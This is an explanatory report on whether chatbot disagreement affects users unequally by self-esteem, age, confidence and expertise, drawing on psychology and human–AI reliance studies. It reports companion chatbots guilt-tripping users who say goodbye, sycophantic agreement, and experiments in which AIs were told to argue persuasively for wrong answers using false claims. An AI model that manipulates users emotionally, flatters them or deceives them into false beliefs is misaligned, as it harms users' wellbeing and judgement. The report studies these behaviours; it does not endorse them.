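# Does Disagreement from an AI Harm Some Users More Than Others? Self-Confidence, Age, Mental Health and Expertise

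## What pushback is and how it can harm people unequally

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes disagree with users who ask them for information, comments on drafts and plans, or advice on money, health and personal life. A chatbot might correct a date, dispute an opinion, or decline to agree that the user was right to walk out on a friend. People differ in how they take disagreement and criticism from one another, and they may also differ in how they take it from a machine. Psychologists and AI researchers have only partly tested whether the same reply does more harm to some users, such as teenagers, novices in a subject, and people with low self-esteem or a mental illness.

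Suppose two people each show a chatbot the same plan for a café, which assumes a full room every lunchtime from the first week. The chatbot tells them both that the forecast is far too high and that, at a realistic level of trade, the rent would use up their savings within a year. One of them lowers the forecast, looks for a smaller site and comes back with a second draft, while the other gives up on the café.

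The criticism may have harmed the person who gave up. But if the café was going to fail anyway, quitting protected that person's savings, and the one who revised the plan may still lose theirs. The same uncertainty applies to real founders. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) studied competitions in which human judges rank new ventures, and found that negative feedback raised the rate at which founders abandoned their ventures by 13 percent. An earlier version of the work, *Are New Venture Competitions Useful?* (Howell, 2017), found that the judges' rankings predicted later success even in competitions that never told founders their rank. Low-ranked ventures were therefore less likely to succeed, and some of the founders who quit were probably right to.

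For AI advice, the nearest real parallel comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, researchers gave a random set of small-business owners access to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They detected no average effect on revenues and profits. However, the assistant made owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start do nearly 10 percent worse, while strong performers may have gained more than 15 percent. The difference seemed to come from which advice the owners chose to carry out, rather than the questions they asked or the advice they got. The assistant gave advice of all kinds, so the study did not test criticism in particular, but it does show that the same tool can help some users and harm others.

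### Pushback and pressure

In this report, pushback is any reply in which an AI disagrees with, corrects, criticises or declines to endorse what the user said or did. Much of the AI literature instead uses the word for a user's challenge to the model. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for example, uses "user pushback" for cases such as a user calling a correct answer about the capital of the UK false, after which the model drops the answer. That paper is about sycophancy in the broad sense, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit, which is the opposite failing to harsh or mistaken pushback.

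Pressure is repeated or emotional pushing towards a belief or action, which goes beyond stating a disagreement once with reasons. Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, provide clear examples. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes chatbots that answered a user's goodbye with pleas such as "Don't I matter to you at all?" Some people kept reassuring the chatbot after plainly saying they were leaving. These chatbots used pressure without pushback, since they didn't correct or criticise anything. A chatbot that makes the same objection to the café five times uses both. Evidence that pressure upsets people therefore does not show that one reasoned objection would.

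### Self-esteem is not confidence in an answer

Calling someone "confident" can mean at least two things. Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth. Psychologists distinguish its lasting level, trait self-esteem, from its level at a given moment, state self-esteem, which can drop after a bad meeting and recover by the evening. Judgement confidence is how sure a person is of a particular answer or decision. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a given kind of task, such as writing or running a business, is narrower than self-esteem but broader than judgement confidence.

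Self-esteem is related to some extent to how people rate their own performance. *Low self-esteem and the formation of global self-performance estimates in emerging adulthood* (Rouault, Will and colleagues, 2022) tested 57 young adults from the top and bottom tenths of self-esteem in a much larger sample. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots. Both groups did about equally well, but the low self-esteem group rated their own performance lower.

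Self-esteem is only loosely linked to confidence in single decisions. In *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025) asked 327 adults to rate their confidence after every decision in two tasks, and measured their self-esteem by questionnaire. For each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) that people scored higher on anxiety and depression, their self-esteem was 0.73 standard deviations lower, but their confidence in single decisions was only 0.12 lower. People with more compulsive symptoms were slightly more confident in single decisions, although compulsivity was associated with low self-esteem when the researchers analysed all the measures together in one model. *Relation between parenting style and confident decision-making in a student population* found that decision confidence had no association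 with self-esteem and only a weak one with self-efficacy.

A would-be café owner may have a low opinion of herself but be quite certain about local rents, or be very self-assured but have no idea what they are. We can therefore learn little about people with low self-esteem from an experiment that varies how sure people are of an answer, and little about people who are unsure of an answer from a study of self-esteem.

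### Four outcomes of one objection

When an AI disagrees with someone, that person may yield, meaning they change their answer or opinion towards the one the AI argues for. Whether this is good for them depends on who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible cases. A user who starts out wrong relies on the AI correctly if they switch to its correct answer, and relies too much on themselves if they keep their own. A user who starts out right over-relies on the AI if they give way to its wrong answer, and does well to hold firm.

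Yielding to an AI's objection helps users when the objection is correct and harms them when it is wrong. Experiments with AIs deliberately set up to be wrong confirm that people yield to wrong objections often enough to matter.

A user can also come away hurt or discouraged, whether or not they changed their mind. "I felt offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed", wrote one participant in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, who added that they would probably not eat after reading the reply. Trainee counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) felt overwhelmed when an AI criticised most of what they wrote. Low mood and lost confidence are separate kinds of hurt. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), an AI-written summary of the good points improved the mood of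 people who had just received critical feedback on their writing, but it did not stop their self-efficacy as writers from falling.

The user may also end the conversation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used logs of real ChatGPT conversations to compare what users did after the chatbot clearly challenged a position of theirs with what they did after it endorsed one. Users left slightly more often after a challenge. After a challenge, 20.5 percent of those who replied disputed what the chatbot had said, compared with 8.2 percent after an endorsement. Whether the chatbot was right made little difference, as users disputed 19 percent of the challenges that an AI judge rated correct and 24 percent of those it rated incorrect. Huang did not assign the challenges at random, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of these results. It is also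 unclear why users left, since they may have been offended or may have gone to act on the chatbot's advice.

Being easily influenced is therefore different from being harmed. Someone who readily changes their mind benefits from a chatbot that is usually right. Someone who never does can be seriously harmed by keeping a false belief about a drug dose, and a third person may concede nothing and still feel miserable for a week. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts both rejecting correct advice and accepting incorrect advice as failures, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. An experiment that only counts changed minds measures influence. To measure harm, researchers must also record who was right, or how people felt and what they did afterwards.

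### What a claim of unequal harm requires

To say that pushback harms people with low self-esteem more is to say that self-esteem is a moderator: a characteristic of the person or situation that makes the same treatment have a larger or smaller effect. The claim is about the *effect* of pushback, and it is easy to mistake a difference in general wellbeing for it. Imagine an experiment that scores wellbeing from 0 to 100, with these averages:

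| | Without pushback | With pushback | Effect of pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| High self-esteem | 70 | 65 | −5 |

In this table, pushback lowers the scores of both the low and high self-esteem groups by 5 points, so it does not harm them unequally. The low group feels far worse than the high group after pushback, 45 against 65, but the gap is the same 20 points without it. If the low group had dropped to 40 instead, the effects would be −10 and −5, and self-esteem would be a moderator. Clinical researchers make the same distinction. *Personalised psychotherapy in primary care* separates predictors, which indicate how well a patient will do whatever treatment they get, from moderators, which indicate whether they will do better on one treatment than on another. A survey showing that depressed chatbot users are less happy than other users has identified,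 at most, a predictor.

*A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops* found that positive feedback raised state self-esteem and negative feedback lowered it, and that both effects were substantially larger in adolescents than in adults. The study did not involve AI, but such differences in sensitivity matter for how to protect users. *Prenatal programming of environmental sensitivity* describes both an older psychiatric model, in which some people are more vulnerable to bad experiences, and the theory of differential susceptibility, in which the same people also gain more from good ones. If the second theory holds for pushback, shielding sensitive users from all criticism would also deprive them of the criticism that helps most.

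A moderator can interact with a treatment in two ways. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls the interaction quantitative when the treatment helps everyone but helps some people more, and qualitative when it helps one group and is useless or harmful to another. The estimates from Kenya seem to show a qualitative interaction.

A claim that AI disagreement harms some users more than others has to pass a test for interaction, which directly tests whether the effect differs between groups. The usual mistake is to analyse each group separately and conclude that the groups differ because the effect is statistically significant in only one. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) illustrates this with an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug. The drug cuts the risk of death by 29 percent in 260 younger patients and by 27 percent in 500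 older ones, but only the older group's result is significant, because that group is larger. The test for interaction gives a p-value of 0.89, which is no evidence that the drug's effect differs between the groups.

A difference between groups in how much pushback harms them is hard to detect, even when it exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If an experiment has two equal groups of people, each half treated and half untreated, every average rests on a quarter of the participants. The estimated difference between the two effects is then twice as uncertain as the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, which Gelman takes as a reasonable default, it is four times smaller relative to its uncertainty, so detecting it equally well takes four squared, or sixteen,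 times as many people. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10 percent chance of detecting the difference, and estimates of the difference that reach significance will on average exaggerate it more than threefold. If pushback harms one group and doesn't affect the other, the same sample size is enough for both. Still, finding no difference between groups in a study of a few hundred people is weak evidence that none exists. The size of the estimates matters as well as their significance. Researchers often give it as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

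*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the right comparison because it held the reply fixed and changed the user. The study took answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money and had another AI model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. With no information about the user, the judge model rated the answers around 5, "safe". When it also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the identical answers about 3, "somewhat unsafe". These ratings measure the risk an AI judge expected, since no vulnerable person received the advice. The study also covered advice in general, rather than only answers that disagreed with the user.

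### Yielding and accuracy: a worked example

Take a question with two possible answers, so that whenever the AI disagrees with the user exactly one of them is right. Let *r* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and suppose the user yields with probability *y* whoever is right. There are two ways for the user to end up right. The AI is right and the user yields, which has probability *yr*, or the AI is wrong and the user holds out, which has probability (1 − *y*)(1 − *r*). Altogether:

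P(user ends up right) = *yr* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *r*)

If the AI is right in 80 percent of disagreements, a user who yields 30 percent of the time ends up right in 38 percent of them, and a user who yields 70 percent of the time ends up right in 62 percent. If the AI is right in only 30 percent, the same two users end up right in 58 and 42 percent, respectively. Rearranging the formula to (1 − *r*) + *y*(2*r* − 1) shows that yielding more often helps when *r* is above one half, harms when it is below, and makes no difference at exactly one half.

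Real people do a little better than this user because they yield somewhat more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent, so it was right in about 62 percent of disagreements (*r* ≈ 0.62). People accepted the right advice 34 percent of the time and the wrong advice 20 percent of the time. With these AIs, they made more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. On those figures, they ended up right in roughly 52 percent of disagreements, compared with 38 percent if they had never yielded and 62 percent if they had always yielded.

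The gap between 34 and 20 percent protects users, and it does not necessarily widen when people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some of them could see that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications. They followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and got no better at catching its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much the gap can matter. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, depending on which recommendations they follow.

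The value of *r* depends on the user as well as the AI. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases but in only 62 percent of disagreements, because the many cases in which person and AI were both right drop out. This effect is stronger for better users. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. If the user is right 60 percent of the time, the AI is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements. If the user is right 90 percent of the time, the AI is right in only about 31 percent. These are nearly the two values of *r* in the example above, though the AI is the same in both cases. A habit of giving way to it would therefore help a novice but harm an expert.

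## Self-esteem and ease of persuasion in research before chatbots

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied whether people with low self-esteem are easier to persuade. Much of that work grew out of experiments that the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland ran for the US Army during the Second World War to test how well its propaganda changed soldiers' opinions. In one of them, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared a message that gave only the government's side with one that also gave the arguments against it. Education moderated the effect. The two-sided message moved educated men more, while the one-sided message worked better on less educated men who already agreed with the government.

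After World War II, Hovland's group at Yale divided persuasion into steps: a person has to notice a message, understand it and then accept it. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire used those steps to explain why a trait such as self-esteem might have no simple relation to how easily a person is persuaded.

### McGuire's two-stage model

McGuire combined noticing and understanding into one stage, reception. An argument changes someone's mind only if they take it in and then accept it:

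P(influenced) = P(takes the message in) × P(accepts it, having taken it in)

McGuire called the second stage "yielding", but "acceptance" keeps it apart from yielding in the wider sense, which requires both stages.

Self-esteem should affect the two stages in opposite directions. Someone with low self-esteem may be too anxious or distracted to follow a long argument, but they trust their own opinion less and tend to accept what they do follow. Someone with high self-esteem follows the argument easily and is readier to reject it. Some invented numbers show what this can lead to:

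| Self-esteem | Takes the message in | Accepts it, having taken it in | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The group with medium self-esteem is the most easily influenced. Going from low to medium self-esteem raises reception by three quarters and lowers acceptance by only a quarter, so influence goes up. Going from medium to high raises reception by less than a third and halves acceptance, so influence goes down.

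With other numbers, the group with low or high self-esteem would be persuaded most. This flexibility is a weakness, because some pair of curves will fit almost any pattern of opinion change. A proper test has to measure reception separately, for example by asking people what they remember of the message. Reception may also matter less than McGuire supposed, since people can learn a message thoroughly without being persuaded by it.

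### What the pooled experiments found

Rhodes and Wood (1992), in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, pooled the experiments that researchers had run by then. They kept persuasion studies, in which people received a message arguing for a position, apart from conformity studies, in which people mainly learned what others had answered. People with low self-esteem were influenced more than people with high self-esteem in both, by d = −0.16 across 15 persuasion studies and d = −0.31 across 23 conformity studies. (The minus sign means that the low group moved more.)

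These differences are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with low self-esteem would be more influenced about 55 percent of the time in the persuasion studies and 59 percent of the time in the conformity studies. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50 percent.

In studies that sorted people into three levels of self-esteem, the middle group was influenced most (see the table). For persuasion, influence rose by 0.24 from low to medium self-esteem, then fell by 0.12 from medium to high. For conformity, it rose by 0.16, then fell by 0.27. The net change for persuasion puts the high group slightly above the low group, the reverse of the two-group result. The findings therefore depend a good deal on where researchers draw the line between "low" and "high", and comparing only two groups can miss the people who are easiest to influence.

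Rhodes and Wood also found some direct support for the reception stage. People with higher self-esteem remembered more of the message (d = 0.32), although only four studies measured this. Results varied widely between studies, and self-esteem made no reliable difference in children.

If the model also applies to chatbots, which these experiments did not test, short, blunt disagreement should move people with low self-esteem more than a long argument does. Almost anyone can take in a one-line reply such as "No, that forecast is far too high," so reception is close to 1 for everybody and influence depends almost entirely on acceptance. With the invented numbers above, a one-line objection would sway 80 percent of the low group, 60 percent of the middle group and 30 percent of the high group, while the long argument would sway 32, 42 and 27 percent. The long argument would sway more of the low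 group only if its reasons raised acceptance by more than its length lowered reception.

The pooled results fit this, since the gap between high and low self-esteem was about twice as large in the conformity studies, where there was less to take in. But conformity experiments differ from persuasion experiments in other ways too, such as often making people answer in front of a group. Chatbot users can also reread a long reply, unlike people listening to a speech, so self-esteem may affect reception less with chatbots than it did in the laboratory.

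### Failing at the task itself

The meta-analysis's result on feedback may be its most useful one for understanding pushback. Some experimenters told participants they had done badly, then gave them other people's answers. Participants conformed more when the feedback was about the same task (d = −0.48), a larger difference than the one between people with high and low self-esteem. More general negative feedback did not have this effect.

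This suggests that confidence in the task matters apart from general self-esteem. Someone who has just got several answers wrong also has good reason to rely more on other people's. The would-be café owner who is certain about local rents might keep her view until a chatbot shows that she has misread two leases. She may then accept its third correction more readily, whether or not it is right. These studies did not involve AI, but later experiments measure people's confidence in an answer before an AI disputes it.

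### Group pressure and hostile questioning

Newer conformity research gives less reason to think that self-esteem matters. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after a group of his assistants had unanimously given a wrong answer. The real participants went along with the group in more than a third of these trials. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and measured their self-esteem with a standard ten-item questionnaire. The students gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time without payment and 25 percent of the time when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader had expected students with higher self-esteem to conform less, but self-esteem made no detectable difference. Intelligence and the need for approval did not predict conformity across the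 whole sample either. Only openness to new experience did, with more open students conforming less, but the researchers want this result replicated because they measured openness with just two questions.

With 202 students, the analysis had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting an effect of self-esteem as large as the one Rhodes and Wood estimated for conformity, so its null result is far from decisive. The earlier studies that Franzen and Mader review had mixed results. In one Japanese study, self-esteem made no difference when two other people answered first, but people with higher self-esteem conformed less in groups of four. In another study, female students with low self-esteem conformed more to a fellow witness.

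The criticism used in research on police interviews is closer to a chatbot's correction than the pressure from an Asch group, which is unanimous but never tells people that they are wrong. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a common test, an interviewer reads out a story and asks questions about it, many of them misleading. The interviewer then tells the person that they have made mistakes and must answer again. Researchers count how many misleading questions the person went along with the first time (Yield 1) and how many answers they changed after the criticism.

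Baxter, Jackson and Bain (2003), in *Interrogative suggestibility*, gave this test to people with high and low self-esteem, using an interviewer who was either friendly or abrupt. The abrupt manner made people with low self-esteem more suggestible and people with high self-esteem less so. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the interviewer's manner made no significant difference on average and would have seemed irrelevant if the researchers hadn't measured self-esteem.

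A later experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Interviewer behaviour, interviewee self-esteem and response change in simulated forensic interviews* (McGroarty and Baxter, 2009), 83 people watched a video and answered questions about it that, this time, were not obviously leading. People changed more answers after negative feedback if the interviewer was abrupt, but self-esteem affected neither how many answers they changed nor how much the abrupt manner mattered. With only about 20 people in each combination of self-esteem and manner, the study could easily have missed a real interaction. Participants with low self-esteem did rate the interview as more difficult.

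Hooper, Chou and Browne (2016), in *A systematic review on the relationship between self-esteem and interrogative suggestibility*, found nine studies that met their criteria, and four of them showed no significant correlation between the two. They also complained that researchers had not defined self-esteem clearly. Where a link did appear, it was most notable for Yield 1, which measures how readily people go along with misleading questions before anyone criticises their answers. The part of the test that most resembles pushback comes later, when people are told their answers are wrong. The review gives weaker support to the idea that low self-esteem makes people abandon their answers at that point.

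### Seeing the point without changing one's mind

Research on political opinions has separated finding an objection reasonable from being moved by it, two reactions that McGuire's model tends to combine. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans for their views on climate policy and free trade, then showed them counterarguments to their answers. Each counterargument was presented as coming from an unbiased expert report, which is similar to how a chatbot's disagreement might look. On each issue, about 43 percent of people moved towards the counterargument, nearly half kept their position, and another 8 or 9 percent became more extreme in their original view.

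People who were more conscientious or more introverted were more likely to call the counterargument reasonable, but also more likely to resist it. A user who replies "fair point" to a chatbot may therefore not have changed their mind. Agreeable people also resisted, although Nai and colleagues had expected them to give in. Narcissism, which involves an inflated view of oneself, was somewhat associated with being easier to persuade, which was also unexpected. The study did not measure self-esteem, which is a different trait from narcissism, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who think highly of themselves will always resist persuasion.

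The wish to protect their self-esteem can lead people either to agree with others or to resist them. Pool, Wood and Leck (1998), in *The Self-Esteem Motive in Social Influence*, found that people's self-esteem dropped when they learned that a majority they wanted to belong to disagreed with them. People can avoid such a threat by agreeing, and they sometimes do so before they have heard any argument. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments that warned participants of an upcoming attempt to persuade them. When the topic didn't matter much to them, participants shifted towards the other side in advance, presumably because being persuaded later would make them feel gullible. When the topic had immediate consequences for them, they thought up arguments for their own view and resisted.

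Early agreement of this kind tends to be short-lived. In some of the experiments that Wood and Quinn discuss, people went back to their original opinion once they learned that the persuasive message had been cancelled. Researchers who ask for someone's opinion only once, straight after a disagreement, may therefore mistake a brief act of self-protection for a real change of mind. Most laboratory experiments also use topics that participants care little about. People who show a chatbot their business plan usually care a great deal about it, and they may defend it harder than the laboratory results suggest.

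### Age

Adolescents are somewhat easier to influence than young adults, apparently in part because they are less sure what they want. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, had nearly 800 people aged 14 to 24 choose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The participants then learned what another person preferred and chose again. Younger people shifted further towards the other person's preference, but the correlation with age was only −0.10, so age accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. The same people became less easily influenced over the following year and a half. The researchers used a mathematical model of the choices to estimate how uncertain each person was about their own preferences. That uncertainty fell with age and accounted for the age differences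 in influence.

Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, used a similar model with 166 people aged 10 to 26, who chose between a jar of marbles with a certain small prize and a jar with a larger but uncertain one. In half of the trials they could see what someone else had picked. The model treats another person's choice as extra evidence, which counts for more when someone has little evidence of their own. Suppose a person acts as if they have seen *n* marbles from the risky jar, half of them winners. In the simplest version of the model, seeing someone else choose that jar counts as one more winner, and the estimated chance of winning rises from one half to

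(*n*/2 + 1) / (*n* + 1)

A person who has in effect seen two marbles moves from 50 to 67 percent, while a person who has seen twenty moves from 50 to 52 percent.

In the fitted model, susceptibility to influence fell steadily with age, with no peak in the teenage years. Younger participants were less sure how to choose when they had to estimate the odds from samples, though not when they could see the odds directly. They also gave other people's choices more weight however uncertain they were, so uncertainty explains only part of the difference. In the raw choices, though, younger people were more influenced only when the other person played safe. A risky example affected all ages about equally. If that carried over to chatbots, teenagers would be easier than adults to talk out of a gamble but no easier to talk into one.

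Neither study included anyone over 26, so we can't tell from them how older adults compare. Being easily influenced did not look like a weakness in the teenagers that Reiter and colleagues followed. Among participants under 18, those who had shifted most towards the other person's preferences reported larger improvements in their friendships over the next year and a half. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no link between being easily influenced and drinking, smoking or cannabis use.

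## Experiments in which an AI argues against the user

In nearly all of that older research, people disagreed with other people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more or less persuasive than humans overall. But comparing averages reveals little about which users change their minds. To learn that, researchers have to measure how people differ and then have an AI dispute their answers.

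### Counterarguments to a moral judgement

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came close to a direct test. They gave 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley to another track, where it kills one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge. Participants rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one life for five, and said how confident they were and how difficult they found the judgement. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and answered again.

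Each opposing argument gave reasons from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. The arguments led 32 percent of participants to reverse their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma.

In the switch dilemma, people who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of reversing by 0.57, so someone with a 40 percent chance of reversing would have about a 28 percent chance with one more point of confidence. The estimate for the footbridge dilemma was weaker, at 0.74, and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). People who had found the judgement difficult reversed more often in both dilemmas. Neither general trust in AI nor previous chatbot use predicted reversals in either dilemma.

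Older participants reversed more often than students (39 versus 23 percent in the switch dilemma and 41 versus 32 percent in the footbridge dilemma), but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The researchers also measured how far ratings moved, whether or not they crossed the middle of the scale. Older participants' ratings moved significantly more than students' in the switch dilemma and about as much in the footbridge dilemma.

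A lack of confidence can't explain the age difference, because the older group started out more confident than the students on both problems. Their odds of reversing on the switch dilemma were about 2.1 times the students' in the raw figures, and 4.6 times in a model that held confidence, difficulty, IQ, trust and chatbot experience equal. The adjusted estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 15.5.

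Cognitive ability mattered only in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults who reversed in that dilemma had lower scores on nine of the ten parts of a standard intelligence test than those who didn't, although the overall difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). In the model that included both age groups, each extra IQ point was associated with 6 percent lower odds of reversing (odds ratio 0.94), and 15 extra points with about 60 percent lower odds. The older adults had an average IQ of 116, so the effect may be larger in a more typical group. No participant reported a history of psychiatric disorder, so we can't infer from these results how people with a mental illness would respond.

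Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people used the AI's argument to avoid the effort of reasoning through a hard case. The technology may also have impressed older people more, since only 9 of the 74 older adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 47 of the 56 students. Another possible explanation is that most people had been willing to pull the switch, and the arguments against it often appealed to moral rules, which older people tend to weigh more heavily.

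The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The study was also so small that, by their own calculation, it could reliably detect a difference between groups only if one group's odds of reversing were about three and a half times the other's. Because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, we can't say whether the people who reversed were better or worse off.

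A more basic problem is that the study had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument. Some people will change an answer simply because they are asked again, and unsure people may do so most. They may also have started nearer the middle of the scale, where moving a single step could count as a reversal. So although low confidence predicted reversals in this study, we can't tell whether unsure people yield more to an AI or just give less stable answers.

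*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial comparison, because its AI sometimes agreed with the user. In the study, 81 people without medical training read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. A synthetic voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice, with a short explanation, and participants chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of the trials in which the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 percent of those in which it confirmed their choice. The 1.2 percent is probably lower than the rate at which people would switch if they were asked again without any advice, because the AI's agreement gave them a reason to keep their answer.

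Whether the AI's voice sounded human or like a machine made no detectable difference. Participants' confidence rose after the AI agreed with them and barely changed, on average, after it disagreed. That average could hide changes in opposite directions. People who switched to the AI's diagnosis may have felt surer because they now had support for it, while people who kept their own may have felt less sure after hearing an argument against it. Researchers would have to report these two groups separately to see whether disagreement lowers the confidence of some users and not others.

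### Advisers that are consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with right answers, which makes it possible to tell whether yielding helped or harmed a participant. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. For one question, they had to decide which is smoother relative to its size, a billiard ball or the Earth. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each.

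In these experiments, the adviser was usually an AI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. An AI that argues like this over several messages is pressuring the user as well as disagreeing, so these experiments probably overstate the effect of a single objection.

On the first four questions, the AI was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. This is how often it won people over on that last question:

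| Last question | Did participants learn the right answers as they went? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one they were most confidently right about (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one they were most confidently right about (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

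When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they became warier of an AI with a bad record. Without that feedback, a bad record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the last row was not significant (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser. Both AIs argued for a wrong answer on that question.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found more resistance to a deceptive AI. People complied with it less as the questions went on, while their compliance with a truthful AI stayed stable. Those who had already resisted the deceptive AI were especially likely to resist it again. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback were also less likely to accept false claims on some of the early questions, but this did not make them more sceptical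 of the AI later.

Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. A café owner who accepts a chatbot's lower forecast may wait a year to find out whether it was accurate, and even then the weather or a new competitor could explain the café's sales. Users who can't check the answers may keep deferring to a chatbot that is often wrong in their field.

### Confidence helps people keep right answers

In every one of the four experiments, people who had been less sure of an answer were more likely to abandon it when the AI disagreed. Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 disagreements with an AI to see whether this depended on who was right. They used only first and last questions, where the AI's earlier record could not distort the comparison. Their model gives these chances that the AI wins the person over:

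| Person's confidence beforehand | Person was right, AI wrong | Person was wrong, AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

People who were 50 percent confident followed the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. People who were 90 percent confident were much better at keeping right answers and only a little worse at giving up wrong ones. So true claims had an advantage over false ones almost only among people who were already confident. The researchers had not planned this exploratory analysis in advance.

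We can use these rates to extend the earlier worked example, in which *r* is the share of disagreements where the AI is right. A person now yields with one probability when the AI is right and another when it is wrong:

P(user ends up right) = *r* × P(yields to a right AI) + (1 − *r*) × P(holds out against a wrong AI)

If the AI is right in 80 percent of disagreements, the unsure person ends up right in 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 70 percent of them. The confident person also ends up right in 70 percent. If the AI is right in only 30 percent, the unsure person ends up right in about 38 percent and the confident one in 51 percent. So being unsure costs people nothing when the AI is usually right, and a good deal when it is usually wrong. (The calculation gives both people the same *r*, which in practice would be lower for someone with good reason to be confident.)

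In these experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants had given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so confidence may be a better guide to accuracy on everyday matters.

The conversations could also leave people much surer without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, participants were at first 21 percent confident, on average, in their answer to the last question. After arguing with the AI, they were 76 percent confident in whichever answer they then gave, while the share who were right went from 51 to 47 percent. In the fourth experiment, participants began about 90 percent confident. Among those who had a human adviser, confidence fell to 78 percent and the share who were right rose from 50 to 61 percent. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the AI model, but in both the adviser was right about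 half the time on that question.

Most participants were American psychology students, and none earned anything extra for answering correctly. The researchers measured opinions straight after each conversation, so some of the switching may not have lasted.

### Bare contradiction, argument and flattery

In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message that the correct answer was X. On the last question, this message persuaded 17 percent of people, compared with 42 percent for a conversation. On the earlier questions, among people who got no feedback, the message persuaded people 25 percent of the time when it was true and 32 percent when it was false. A conversation persuaded people 81 percent of the time for true answers and 48 percent for false ones. Hearing the reasons seems to have helped participants tell good corrections from bad ones.

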